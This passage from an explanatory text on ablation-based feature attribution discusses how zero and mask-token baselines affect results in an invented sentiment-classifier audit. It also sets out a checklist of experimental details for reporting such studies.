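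A stricter control would compare "smartest" with other adjectives, since zeroing an adjective may disturb the model more than zeroing "the". Suppose removing each of the review's five other adjectives causes an average drop of 0.16 with zeros and 0.05 with the mask token. The drop for "smartest" is then larger by 0.14 with zeros and 0.12 with the mask token, so the finding holds with both methods.

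The auditor may conclude that this model's confidence in this review depends more on "smartest" than on any other word tested, and that this finding holds without using zeros. They may also report that the word wasn't decisive, because the model still classifies the review as positive without it, at 0.60 or 0.73. They shouldn't present 0.15 or 0.18 as the word's true contribution, since the artefact may be larger or smaller for "smartest" than for the other words.

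To claim that the model generally relies on "smartest", the auditor would need to test many reviews that contain it. A claim about what models learn from these data would also require several models trained with different random seeds.

If the drop with the mask token had been only 0.03, the two fillers would have given conflicting results. The auditor could then say that a zero vector in that position lowers the output, but not that the model relied on the word. A third method, such as attention masking, might help explain the conflict.

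### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, covering the question, the method and the evidence. They accept that results depend on the baseline, as long as researchers state the baseline and don't present their result as the only correct one. The checklist includes the baseline but not where in the computation it enters, which can change the result when the baseline is zero. They also write that a zero baseline is "almost always wrong" for images and recommend a blurred or average image instead, but this advice makes sense only where zero means black.

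For an experiment that removes features, others need the following details to repeat it:

- **Model:** the exact version, and whether its training included the filler.
- **Output:** the class, and whether the scores use probabilities, logits or accuracy.
- **Unit removed:** token, word, pixel, square or segment, with its size. For text, also how the experiment treats repeated words and words of several tokens.
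- **Place of the zero:** for text, whether it replaces the token number, the word embedding, the sum of the embeddings or the normalised vector. For images, whether it comes before or after normalisation, and the resulting colour.
- **What stays intact:** special tokens, positions and the attention mask.
- **Share removed:** the number and percentage of features at each step, and whether the removals accumulate.
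- **Random control:** the number of draws, how they match the chosen features in number, size and shape, and the spread of the results as well as the average.
- **Fully replaced input:** the model's output when the filler replaces every feature.
- **Second replacement:** all the main results again with another method, including any that disagree.
- **Sample:** how many inputs the experimenter tested, how they chose them, and the random seeds.

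A link to the code helps, but readers shouldn't have to search the code for the baseline value. One ablated image or line of ablated text would also show them what the model received.

When two studies' results differ, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output and use the same features. The next steps are to compare the baselines and removal methods, and then to measure the error from limited sampling. The difference comes from the attribution methods themselves only if none of these factors explains it.

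A description of the invented audit could be this short: "We zeroed the word embedding of one token at a time, before BERT added the position and segment embeddings. We left the special tokens and attention mask unchanged. Zeroing 'smartest' lowered the probability of 'positive' by 0.30, from 0.90 to 0.60. The average drop for the 30 other single-token words was 0.12 (range 0.04 to 0.21). When we used the mask token instead, the drop was 0.17 for 'smartest' and averaged 0.02 for the other words (range −0.03 to 0.08). With every word replaced, the probability was 0.72 for zeros and 0.52 for mask tokens. We tested one review and one trained model, whose fine-tuning included neither zeroed embeddings nor mask tokens."
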